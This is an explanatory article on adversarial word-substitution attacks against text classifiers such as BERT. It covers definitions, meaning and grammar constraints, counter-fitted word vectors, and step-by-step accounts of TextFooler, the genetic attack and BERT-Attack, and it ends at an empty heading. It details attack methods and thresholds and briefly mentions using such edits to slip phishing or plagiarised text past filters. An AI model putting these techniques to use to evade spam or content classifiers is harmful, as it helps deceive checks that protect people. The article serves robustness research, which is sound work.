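# Semantic and syntactic constraints on adversarial text examples

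## What a changed sentence must keep to count as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers first studied such inputs mainly in image recognition, then extended the idea to language. There the usual target is a text classifier, a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. A common method is the word-substitution attack, which replaces a few words, checks the label, and repeats until the label changes. The model under attack is called the victim classifier.

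In the review "This movie had terrible acting," replacing "terrible" with "horrific" keeps the reviewer's negative opinion of the acting, while replacing it with "fantastic" reverses it. If a classifier labels the original negative and both altered versions positive, it is wrong only about the "horrific" version, but a simple count of changed labels would treat both as successful attacks.

The "horrific" swap comes from a real attack. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues attacked a review that complained of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors. Their program changed these to "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", and also changed "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier's prediction changed from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8%. The "fantastic" swap is invented,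 but real attacks produce similar ones. In one review from *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic".

### The definition

Write F for the victim classifier, x for the original text and x′ for the changed one. Write O(x) for the reader's label, meaning the label that a careful human reader gives the text. (Papers on the subject call O a labelling oracle.)

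*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, even if it doesn't resemble any earlier input. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) writes the same idea as F(x′) ≠ O(x′), meaning that the model's answer F(x′) differs from the reader's answer O(x′). This difference is surely what people care about, but the definition is hard to work with because somebody has to supply O. An attack may try thousands of candidate sentences on a single text, more than anyone will read.

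So attacks on text use a definition that a program can check. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the general form. An attack has a goal, which is either met or not, and a set of constraints C₁ to Cₙ, each of which is a yes-or-no test on the pair of texts. For a classifier that labelled x correctly to begin with, the changed text x′ succeeds when

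F(x′) ≠ F(x), and Cᵢ(x, x′) is true for every i from 1 to n.

Here, a changed text is an acceptable adversarial example if it makes the victim classifier give any wrong label and meets every constraint the setting requires. A targeted attack aims for one particular label, and an attack on a translation system might aim to change every word of the translation, but the constraints apply in the same way.

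This version omits O, so the constraints must account for how a reader would judge x′. If they admit texts whose correct label has changed, the attack will count the classifier's correct answers as failures.

### Why the rule for images does not carry over

An image is a grid of numbers, so the difference between two images has a measurable size, and the usual constraint keeps that size within a small bound ε, written ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as small but deliberately worst-case. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the standard illustration, in which a network labels one picture "panda" and gives a different label to a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. If nobody can see a difference, people will give both pictures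 the same label, so O(x′) = O(x) holds without a separate constraint.

Even for images, limiting the size of an alteration preserves the correct label only if the bound is well chosen. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, and overly rigid models still classified it as a 3. They also attacked a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test digits, no alteration within a stated bound could change its correct answer. On images altered within that bound, the model agreed with human labellers 60% of the time when a program had made the alterations and 12% of the time when people had made them by hand. The guarantee held, but it wrongly assumed that the altered image still showed the same digit.

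The inference can't be applied to text, because no change to a word like "terrible" is too small to notice. Alzantot and colleagues accept that readers can perceive every change. They also reject the workaround of representing each word as a vector (a list of numbers that places related words near one another) and limiting the distance between vectors, because swapping every word for a near neighbour without regard to syntax still produces sentences that look odd. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that text has no standard distance comparable to ‖x − x′‖ for images.

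The distances that a program can easily compute don't rank replacement words by how well they preserve meaning. Replacing "terrible" in a review with "horrific" or with "fantastic" changes one word either way. Counting letters is worse. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It is 5 from "terrible" to "horrific" but only 3 from "terrible" to "terrific", so any limit loose enough to allow the harmless swap also allows one that reverses the review. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a study of the text side of the image-and-caption model CLIP, addresses a version of this problem by forbidding any edit that creates a new English word, since changing one character can turn one word into another and make an image generator draw a different object.

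Tramèr and colleagues argue that finding a distance that always orders texts correctly would be as hard as solving the classification task itself. Suppose a distance is perfectly aligned with the reader's label, so that from any starting text, every text with the same label is closer than every text with a different one. Given at least one labelled example per label, a classifier could then label any new text correctly by copying the label of its nearest example, since an example with the right label is always closer than one with a wrong label. For film reviews, a similarity test that was never wrong about sentiment could therefore replace the victim classifier. Real similarity tests are approximations, so their error rate matters in practice.

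### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on text attacks into four groups, building on a list by Gilmer and colleagues that covered attacks in general. They illustrate each group by damaging the Shakespeare line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

Semantic constraints require the changed sentence x′ to mean the same as the original sentence x. Changing "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" violates them. Attacks include this constraint mainly because, for almost every task, a sentence that keeps its meaning also keeps its correct label.

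Grammaticality constraints forbid new grammatical errors. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" violates these constraints, although readers can still understand it. The constraints matter to someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a plagiarism checker, because the paper must still be in correct English for its readers.

Overlap constraints limit how much the original and changed sentences may differ on the surface. The measure can be Levenshtein distance or a score such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts shared runs of words. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" violates such a limit. An attacker who is willing to misspell words needs a limit like this, and so does a defender who wants to prove that a model withstands every change up to a given number of edits. *perturber* (2026), a tool that rewrites text while trying to keep its meaning, uses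 edit distance for a different purpose. A language model judges whether the meaning survived, and edit distance separately confirms that the text changed. Without that second check, a high score for kept meaning might only mean that the tool had hardly changed anything.

Non-suspicion requires that readers not suspect the text has been altered. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but the first recorded use of "gonna" dates from 1806, and a reader who knows Shakespeare would wonder whether the line had been changed. What counts as suspicious depends on the setting, so a sentence that passes in a kindergartner's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

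Few attackers need all four. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get it past an automatic copyright check. Viewers know that someone has tampered with the picture, but they will put up with odd cropping or a thick border so long as they can watch the fight. The attacker therefore has to preserve the content but doesn't have to avoid suspicion. Morris and colleagues make the same point about people who download an illegal PDF. By contrast, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, argue for keeping non-suspicion on the list because a phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then convince a person who may have been told to look out for clumsy English.

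Some of the four groups are easier to automate than others. *The importance of constraints*, in the documentation for the open-source text-attack library TextAttack, describes tests for overlap, grammaticality and semantics. Tonni and colleagues observe that non-suspicion has mostly had no automatic test.

### When the classifier ought to change its label

In the terrible acting example, we assume that the classifier labelled the original correctly, so F(x) = O(x), and that the task has only two labels. When the sentence is changed, the reader's label and the classifier's label can each stay the same or change.

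| | Classifier keeps its label | Classifier changes its label |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader's label stays** ("terrible" to "horrific") | Right | Wrong: it responded to a change that makes no difference to the label |
| **Reader's label changes** ("terrible" to "fantastic") | Wrong: it failed to respond to a change that reverses the label | Right |

The bottom row, which people get wrong, follows from the definitions. After the "fantastic" swap, O(x) is negative and O(x′) is positive. A classifier that keeps its label still outputs negative, so F(x′) = F(x) = O(x) ≠ O(x′), which is an error. A classifier that changes its label can only change it to positive, so F(x′) = O(x′), which is correct. With three or more labels, a changed label can still be wrong, since a classifier could move from negative to neutral when readers say positive. The other three cells hold for any number of labels.

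None of this is controversial. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, state that when an edit changes the true label, a robust model should output the new one. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) notes that a model could be "totally correct" to change its output after a negation. Michel and colleagues make a similar point about translation, where "he's very friendly" passes as a valid attack on "he's very adversarial" unless somebody checks meaning. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call an example fickle if the model changes its answer when it should not (top right in the table), and obstinate if the model keeps its answer when it should change it (bottom left). Obstinate examples need their own tests.

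Attacks check whether the classifier's label has changed, but not whether the correct label has changed too. Most papers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted texts for which the attack finds a version that changes the classifier's label and passes the attack's own filters. If the filters let through a word such as "fantastic" that reverses a review, the success rate goes up each time the classifier labels the reversed review correctly. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attributes such cases to the similarity model inside the filter, since there is no reason to expect the classifier's outputs F(x) and F(x′) to agree if the meaning has changed.

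Of the four constraints, the "fantastic" swap breaks only semantics. It replaces one adjective with another, so the syntax is unchanged. It changes one word in five, as the "horrific" swap does, so it also meets the overlap constraint. (A tight limit on letter edits would not separate the good swaps from the bad, because "fantastic" and "appalling" are both 9 edits away from "terrible", yet "appalling" leaves the review negative.) A short review that praises the acting would not look suspicious either. So if an attack's test of meaning misses this swap, tests of the other three constraints will not catch it.

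Real attacks are usually messier. TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack, changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues include this example among the violations they found. "Baffling" changes the meaning, and "motorbike" would at least make a reader suspicious.

The table does not apply when a reader cannot give the altered text any label. Tramèr and colleagues put inputs that people cannot classify in a separate "garbage" class. For text, that class can be large. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports how human judges rated a competition team's attacked texts: 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. These figures should not be read as typical, because the texts all came from one dataset and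 96% of them targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, which may have pushed the attack towards rougher edits. The team plausibly explains the results by noting that its program chose words that fit the surrounding sentence, and an antonym usually fits as well as a synonym does.

### Same label, same meaning, natural look

The table is based on the reader's label, while the semantics constraint is about meaning. A change is label-preserving if the reader's label stays the same, and meaning-preserving if readers agree that the text still means the same thing. For most tasks, preserving meaning is the stricter requirement.

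Changing "terrible acting" to "terrible lighting" keeps the review just as negative but changes the complaint. Even replacing "terrible" with "fantastic" can preserve the label if there is enough surrounding text. The full review in the attack by Alzantot and colleagues uses "terrible" three times. If only the first is replaced, the review praises the acting but still criticizes the plot and the casting. Most readers would presumably still call it negative, although it now gives the opposite opinion of the acting.

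TextAttack's documentation shows an attack on a news story about a pension dispute at Turner Newall and its parent firm, Federal Mogul. The attack, which could replace names only with other names, produced "Knapp Newall" and "Federal Titan", and the classifier's prediction changed from "Business" at 75% to "Sci/tech" at 61%. The new text is false as a report, but it is still a good test of the classifier because a story about pensions and unions is a business story whatever the companies are called.

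A swap can also keep the meaning but change the correct label, although examples are rarer. Morris and colleagues imagine a task in which the classifier has to say whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" can do this. In the same task, the "winter's day" swap from their Shakespeare examples changes what the line means but not its period. So whether a swap preserves the label depends on both the swap and the task. Chen and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their premise is "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", and the statement to check is "we should have some outdoor activities". Changing "great" to "bad" makes the premise rather strange, but the statement still follows from the premise's second half.

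Papers do not always say whether they measured if the class label was kept or if the meaning was. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) uses "validity" for keeping the class label and asks about meaning separately. *TCAB* had workers rate only the sentiment or toxicity of the altered text, and warns that tests of full meaning often give much lower figures. The percentage of attacked texts reported as "valid" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what question the judges answered.

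Whether a changed sentence must keep its meaning or only its correct label depends on the purpose of the attack. Keeping the label is enough to show that a classifier makes mistakes, and requiring the same meaning would exclude real failures like the one with the company names. An attacker who wants to deliver a message must keep its meaning too. In machine translation the two requirements are nearly the same, because a changed detail in the source should also appear in the output. Michel and colleagues therefore define an adversarial example in translation as one that preserves meaning in the source and destroys it in the translation.

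Looking natural is a separate requirement from keeping the right label and being grammatical. "This movie had fantastic acting" looks natural but has the wrong label. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical, and a patient reader can still work out that it was meant as praise, but hardly anyone would write it. Tonni and colleagues add that some changes look more suspicious than others. They compare two altered versions of a review that began "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One has "gaced" for "graced", which looks like an ordinary typing error. The other begins "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which does not look like a mistake a person would make.

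## How TextFooler and the genetic attack choose synonyms

A fair attack on the "terrible acting" review could replace "terrible" with "horrific" but not with "fantastic". To find suitable replacements, both TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues look up a word's nearest neighbours among word vectors that have been adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

In the paper that introduced the TextAttack software library, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) divide an attack into four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that decides which changes to make. TextFooler and the genetic attack have nearly the same transformation but differ in their constraints and search methods.

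### Why opposites get similar vectors

Programs learn a word's vector from the words that appear near it in text. This relies on the assumption, known as the distributional hypothesis, that words with related meanings appear in similar contexts. "Horrific" and "terrible" both fit the gap in "the acting was ___", so a program that reads enough text gives them similar vectors. But "fantastic" fits the same gap. The neighbouring words show that all three describe acting, but often not which one is praise.

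Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, show that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, can place words with opposite meanings close together. The five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west". They wanted to fix this for dialogue systems, where a program that confuses "cheaper" with "pricey" could recommend the wrong restaurant. Similarly, a word-substitution attack that took its synonyms from GloVe could turn a complaint about an expensive restaurant into praise for an inexpensive one.

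### Counter-fitting

Counter-fitting adjusts a set of already trained word vectors using a list of synonym pairs, S, and a list of antonym pairs, A. It measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cosine similarity, so vectors pointing the same way are at distance 0 and vectors at right angles are at distance 1. Here u and w are two words' original vectors, and u′ and w′ are their adjusted vectors. The method looks for adjusted vectors that make three loss terms small.

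- **Antonym repel:** AR = Σ max(0, δ − d(u′, w′)), summed over the pairs in A. An antonym pair costs something until its distance reaches δ, which Mrkšić and colleagues set to 1.
- **Synonym attract:** SA = Σ max(0, d(u′, w′) − γ), summed over the pairs in S. With γ set to 0, a synonym pair costs something unless its two vectors point the same way.
- **Vector space preservation:** VSP = Σ max(0, d(u′, w′) − d(u, w)), summed over every word and each of its original neighbours within a distance of 0.2. This penalises the method for moving neighbours apart, because the original vectors hold useful information about words on neither list.

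The total cost is C = k₁AR + k₂SA + k₃VSP, and Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight. Their program repeatedly makes small changes to the vectors to lower C. A full run took under two minutes on a laptop.

Here is an invented example with all three weights set to 1. Suppose "terrible" and "fantastic" are a listed antonym pair, "terrible" and "horrific" are a listed synonym pair, and "terrible" and "appalling" are a pair on neither list but start out as close neighbours.

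| Pair with "terrible" | Distance before | Distance after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fantastic (antonym) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| horrific (synonym) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| appalling (unlisted neighbour) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 1.15 | 0.30 |

"Appalling" is now 0.05 further from "terrible", and the formula counts that increase twice, once for each word in the pair. This small loss is outweighed by much larger gains on the other two pairs. Before the adjustment, "fantastic" was closer to "terrible" than "horrific" was, but now it is by far the furthest of the three.

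The synonym and antonym lists came from the Paraphrase Database and WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. Together they supplied 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Mrkšić and colleagues tested the adjusted vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning. The correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a stronger set of vectors called Paragram-SL999. Individual annotators averaged 0.78. For Paragram, the WordNet antonyms accounted for the whole gain.

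The lists have one antonym pair for every six words, so most words have no listed opposite, and counter-fitting can miss opposites that nobody listed. Mrkšić and colleagues print eight pairs that the Paragram vectors had wrongly ranked as very similar. Counter-fitting fixed four, three of which were opposites (sunset and sunrise, south and north, go and come), and all three were on the lists. It did not fix "groom" and "bride". It fixed some unlisted pairs indirectly, such as "happiness" and "luck", but none of these were opposites. Eight pairs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that whether an attack can confuse "terrible" with "fantastic" depends partly on whether someone listed that pair as antonyms.

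### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who can't see inside the victim classifier but can send it texts and read its labels and confidence scores.

The attack starts by finding the words that matter most to the classifier. It deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier again. If Y is the correct label and F_Y(X) is the classifier's confidence in Y for the text X, the importance of a word w is

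I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

If deleting w changes the label to some other label Z, the attack adds the rise in confidence in Z, F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X), to w's importance score. It then works through the words from most to least important. This ranking makes the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead and changed the same share of them, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the full attack.

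TextFooler doesn't replace stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "when". The list in TextAttack's version of the attack also contains "not", "no" and "never", so the attack can't reverse a review by replacing a plain negation, but the list doesn't include "hardly". Morris and colleagues print a review in which TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT's prediction went from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive. The new prediction was partly justified, because the replacement changed the meaning of the phrase.

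For each important word, TextFooler collects up to 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space that have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the word. The candidates then go through two filters.

The first filter is a part-of-speech check. A tagger labels words as nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on, and the attack keeps only candidates with the same tag as the original word. This removes "terribly" as a replacement for "terrible" but keeps "fantastic", which is also an adjective. The check also misses some grammatical errors. TextAttack's version uses broad categories that label both "know" and "knew" as verbs, and it even lets nouns and verbs replace each other. Morris and colleagues found phrases such as "don't really want to knew" in attacked reviews. Jin and colleagues give another example, "A man with headphones is motorcycle", in which "motorcycle" replaced "biking", a word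 that can be a noun or a verb.

The second filter compares whole sentences. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a sentence into one vector, encodes the text with and without the swap, and the attack drops the candidate if the cosine similarity between the two vectors falls below a threshold ε.

TextFooler now tries each surviving candidate on the classifier. If any of them change the label, it picks the one among those that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. If none do, it makes the swap that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word. This search is greedy because it takes the best swap available for each word and never revisits earlier ones.

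### Tracing the review

Suppose TextFooler attacks the full "terrible acting" review on the classifier that Alzantot and colleagues used, starting with the first "terrible". The classifier initially rates the review 78% negative, as before, and every other score in this example is invented. The word cosines come from the counter-fitting example where possible, and the sentence threshold is TextAttack's, converted to a cosine.

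| Candidate | Word cosine (needs 0.7) | Part of speech | Sentence cosine (needs 0.878) | Confidence in "negative" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fantastic | 0.10 | | | | Rejected by the word vectors |
| terribly | 0.82 | Adverb | | | Rejected by the part-of-speech check |
| gruesome | 0.72 | Adjective | 0.86 | | Rejected by USE |
| appalling | 0.80 | Adjective | 0.95 | 74% | Passes, but moves the classifier less |
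| horrific | 0.90 | Adjective | 0.96 | 70% | Chosen |

Neither "appalling" nor "horrific" changes the label, so the attack keeps "horrific" and moves on to the second "terrible". Replacing that with "horrific" too might lower the classifier's confidence in "negative" to 58%, and using "horrifying" in the third position might lower it to 44%. The label would then change to "positive", and the attack would succeed.

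Suppose counter-fitting had missed the pair and left "fantastic" at its earlier cosine of 0.75. "Fantastic" would then pass the word-vector test and the part-of-speech check, and only USE could still reject it. If it passed USE too, the last step would probably choose it, because that step picks the word that changes the classifier's output most. A good classifier's output should change a lot when "terrible" becomes "fantastic". So a better classifier makes the attack more likely to choose an antonym, unless the filters remove it first.

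Replacing a single word with a synonym can reverse a classifier's prediction. In an example from the TextAttack paper (Morris et al.), TextFooler changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", and a BERT classifier's prediction went from 99% positive to 100% negative.

### The genetic attack

The search by Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered texts and breeds better ones from it. Its basic operation picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds the word's 8 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted space. It discards any more than 0.5 away. A language model trained on a billion words of text then ranks the rest by how well they fit the words on either side. The attack keeps the best 4 and uses the one that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

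The attack applies this operation to 60 copies of the original. If none of them fools the classifier, it keeps the best copy and replaces the other 59 with children. Each child has two parents, chosen at random with better odds for those closer to fooling the classifier. The child takes each word from one parent or the other, then receives one more swap. The attack fails if it hasn't fooled the classifier after 20 generations, or if it has to change more than 20% of the words in a review, or 25% in natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

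The genetic attack has no part-of-speech check and no sentence encoder. Its language model partly replaces the part-of-speech check, since an ungrammatical word usually fits badly, but it can't replace the sentence encoder. "Fantastic acting" is ordinary English, so a language model may well rank it above "horrific acting". The attack also keeps the four highest-ranked candidates however poor they are, so the language model rejects nothing when only four remain. The counter-fitted vectors are therefore the attack's only protection against antonyms.

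In the review complaining of terrible acting, the attack changed five of about forty words, and none of the swaps reversed an opinion. In another of the attack's published examples, changing "The idea is trite" to "The idea is petty" moved the classifier, which was almost undecided to begin with, from 50.5% negative to 63.0% positive. The review is still unfavourable, but "petty" is a different complaint, so the swap preserves the label but not quite the meaning.

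According to a comment in TextAttack's code for a faster version of the genetic attack, the original measured each swap from the current altered text and could replace the same word more than once, which leads to "semantic drift". As a rough calculation, if the vectors have length 1, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 29°. In the worst case, three swaps in a row could each pass the filter and together turn a word's vector by about 87°, which is almost the right angle that counter-fitting aims to put between antonyms. The faster version measures from the original sentence and doesn't allow the same word to be replaced twice.

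TextFooler replaces each word only once, but its sentence-level check has a similar gap. The published pseudo-code compares each new version of the sentence with the previous version, although the accompanying text describes a comparison with the original. TextAttack follows the pseudo-code. Each swap can therefore pass the USE filter even though the swaps together move the sentence further from the original than any single check would allow.

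### Thresholds in the papers and in the software

Many later experiments used TextAttack's versions of these attacks, and their settings differ from those in the papers.

| Setting | Paper | TextAttack's version |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, word vectors | Cosine at least 0.7 | Cosine at least 0.5 |
| TextFooler, part of speech | Must match | Must match, but nouns and verbs may be exchanged |
| TextFooler, USE | Cosine above a preset ε | Angular similarity at least 0.841, which is cosine 0.878 |
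| Genetic attack, word vectors | Euclidean distance at most 0.5, which is cosine 0.875 | Squared distance at most 0.5, which is cosine 0.75 |
| Genetic attack, language model | Best 4 candidates | Best 4 candidates |

TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity of 0.5 comes from its released code. According to comments in TextAttack's code, the paper claims 0.7, but the released code and some test results point to 0.5. Lowering the minimum from 0.7 to 0.5 increases the largest angle allowed between two word vectors from about 46° to 60°.

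The USE threshold is on a different scale, angular similarity, which is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between two vectors in radians. A value of 0.841 corresponds to an angle of 0.5 radians, or about 29°, and a cosine of 0.878. According to the same comments, the number comes from a mistake in the released code, which required a similarity of at least 0.5 but left out the division by π, so it tested whether 1 − θ was at least 0.5. With the division, a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted any two sentences up to 90° apart, so the mistake made the filter much stricter than apparently intended.

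TextAttack's version of TextFooler also encodes only a 15-word window and skips the USE check for shorter texts. "This movie had terrible acting" has five words, so only the word vectors and the part-of-speech check would constrain its substitutions.

For the genetic attack, the difference comes from squaring. Morris and colleagues show that ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos θ when the vectors u and v have length 1, as counter-fitted vectors normally do. A Euclidean distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.875. TextAttack applies the 0.5 threshold to the squared distance, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.75, even though the comment above that line describes it as a Euclidean distance. The formula also means that distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order for vectors of equal length, which explains why Alzantot and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement when they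 tried cosine similarity.

### Success rates and the original human evaluations

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a type of neural network widely used before BERT. They report success on 97% of 1,000 IMDB film reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. When they applied the basic swap greedily, without breeding a population, the success rate fell to 52%. On SNLI, a natural language inference dataset of short sentences, the genetic attack succeeded 70% of the time.

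Jin and colleagues report higher success rates for TextFooler: 99.7% against an LSTM on IMDB and 95.8% on SNLI. Against BERT, the attack cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB, and from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews. Removing the USE filter cut accuracy on MR further, to 6.2%. Without the filter, the attack changed "very expressive" faces to "very diction". With the filter, it chose "very affective", which is a better substitute but still not a good one.

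TextFooler has looser limits on word similarity than the genetic attack, so its higher success rate doesn't show that it searches better. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods against BERT on MR under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's greedy search 91.1%. The greedy search was faster, averaging 77 queries to the classifier per text against 3,226. Small changes to the filters also affect success rates. When Morris and colleagues tested the faster version of the genetic attack for the TextAttack paper, using a stricter language-model test, it succeeded on 73% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM, compared with the 97% originally reported.

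Both teams also asked people about their attacked texts. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 attacked reviews to 20 volunteers and asked whether each was positive or negative. The answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. The volunteers labelled no unaltered reviews for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the other 7.7% came from the attack rather than ordinary disagreement. The volunteers also rated how alike the original and altered versions were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very different. Alzantot and colleagues interpret the average of 2.23 as a small perceived difference, which seems generous because the midpoint of the scale is 2.5.

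Jin and colleagues took 100 attacked texts from each of MR and SNLI and had two native English speakers per task judge them. The judges gave three kinds of answer.

- They rated the grammar of a shuffled mix of original and altered texts from 1 to 5. The average fell from 4.22 to 4.01 on MR and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI.
- They labelled the same mix without being told which texts were altered. The labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI.
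- They compared each altered sentence with its source and called it similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 and 0.86.

The agreement figures are the most relevant to whether the attacks expose real faults. If readers give the altered MR reviews a different label in up to 8% of cases, then some of TextFooler's successes are reviews on which the classifier was right to change its answer. On SNLI the share could be nearly twice as large. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise is that a kid with a red hat is running, and the original statement to check, "a kid is running", follows from it. If "kid" is changed to "girl", the statement may or may not be true, so the correct label changes even though the two words are close in meaning and are not antonyms.

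The similarity averages are harder to interpret. A score of 0.91 could mean that 91% of the sentences were similar and 9% dissimilar, or that 82% were similar and 18% ambiguous. Two sentences can also be similar without meaning the same thing. When Morris and colleagues later asked raters directly whether the changes preserved the meaning, both attacks did noticeably worse.

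## How BERT-Attack and BAE choose words that fit the context

TextFooler's word vectors give a word the same neighbours in every sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where an attack might replace "poor" with "broke", a synonym only when the subject is money. The BAE attack and BERT-Attack, which appeared in the same month, instead take their candidates from a masked language model, which predicts words that fit the whole sentence. This makes "broke" an unlikely candidate. But antonyms, which counter-fitting helps to exclude, become candidates again, because a word and its opposite usually fit the same sentence.

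### Filling a gap

A masked language model such as BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. To fill a gap, it gives every word z in its vocabulary a score s(z), then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(z | the rest of the sentence) = exp(s(z)) / Σ exp(s(v)), summed over every word v in the vocabulary.

The BERT vocabulary has 30,522 entries. Here is an invented example with only four, for the sentence "The acting was ___."

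| Word | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| fantastic | 3.0 | 53% |
| terrible | 2.7 | 39% |
| horrific | 1.0 | 7% |
| Tuesday | −4.0 | 0.05% |

The model rules out "Tuesday" because it doesn't fit, but if the original word was "terrible", the top-ranked replacement is "fantastic", well ahead of "horrific". More training wouldn't fix this, because "The acting was terrible" and "The acting was fantastic" become the same input once the last word is hidden, so the model has to produce the same list for both. In a longer review, the other sentences help somewhat, since a complaint about the plot makes praise for the acting less likely. Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the problem with an example in which the model replaces "good" with "bad" in "the food was good".

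### Predicting a hidden word or a visible one

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tries to reduce the problem by leaving the original word in place. It gives BERT the complete sentence and takes the predictions for the position of the word to be replaced. The top prediction is usually the original word, so the useful candidates are the ones ranked below it. For example, if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, but if "cat" is left in, BERT should predict words closer to it. This also takes less computation, because one run of the model gives predictions for every position, while hiding words takes a new run for each.

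BAE hides the original word when generating replacements, while BERT-Attack leaves it visible. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, describe the two methods clearly but swap their names. Both original papers contradict this account, and a comment in TextAttack's code agrees with the BAE paper. The mix-up may come from an earlier stage, when the attacks rank words by importance and BERT-Attack does hide each word in turn, while BAE deletes it.

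Keeping the original word visible to the model doesn't prevent antonyms. Chiang and Lee found that re-predicting a visible word produced slightly more true synonyms than filling a gap, but also slightly more antonyms.

### The steps of BERT-Attack

1. Hide each word in turn and measure how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls. Rank the words by the size of the fall and keep only a set percentage from the top.
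2. Run BERT once on the unaltered sentence and take its K most probable words at each position.
3. Remove stop words from the candidates and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms.
4. Starting with the most important word, try each candidate on the classifier. Stop if the label changes. Otherwise keep the candidate that most lowers the score for the correct label, and go on to the next word.

Rare words need an extra step, because BERT splits them into pieces. For a word with t pieces and K candidates for each piece, BERT-Attack lists all Kᵗ combinations, ranks them by the probability BERT assigns them, and keeps the top K. With 48 candidates per piece, a three-piece word has 110,592 combinations.

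BERT-Attack has no part-of-speech check, which Li and colleagues present as an advantage because BERT's suggestions should already be grammatical. Against a BERT classifier on IMDB film reviews, the attack cut accuracy to 11.4%, slightly lower than TextFooler did, and changed 4.4% of the words compared with TextFooler's 6.1%. In one review, BERT-Attack changed "i highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. The new label was wrong because the sentence, though unnatural, is still a recommendation.

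### The steps of BAE

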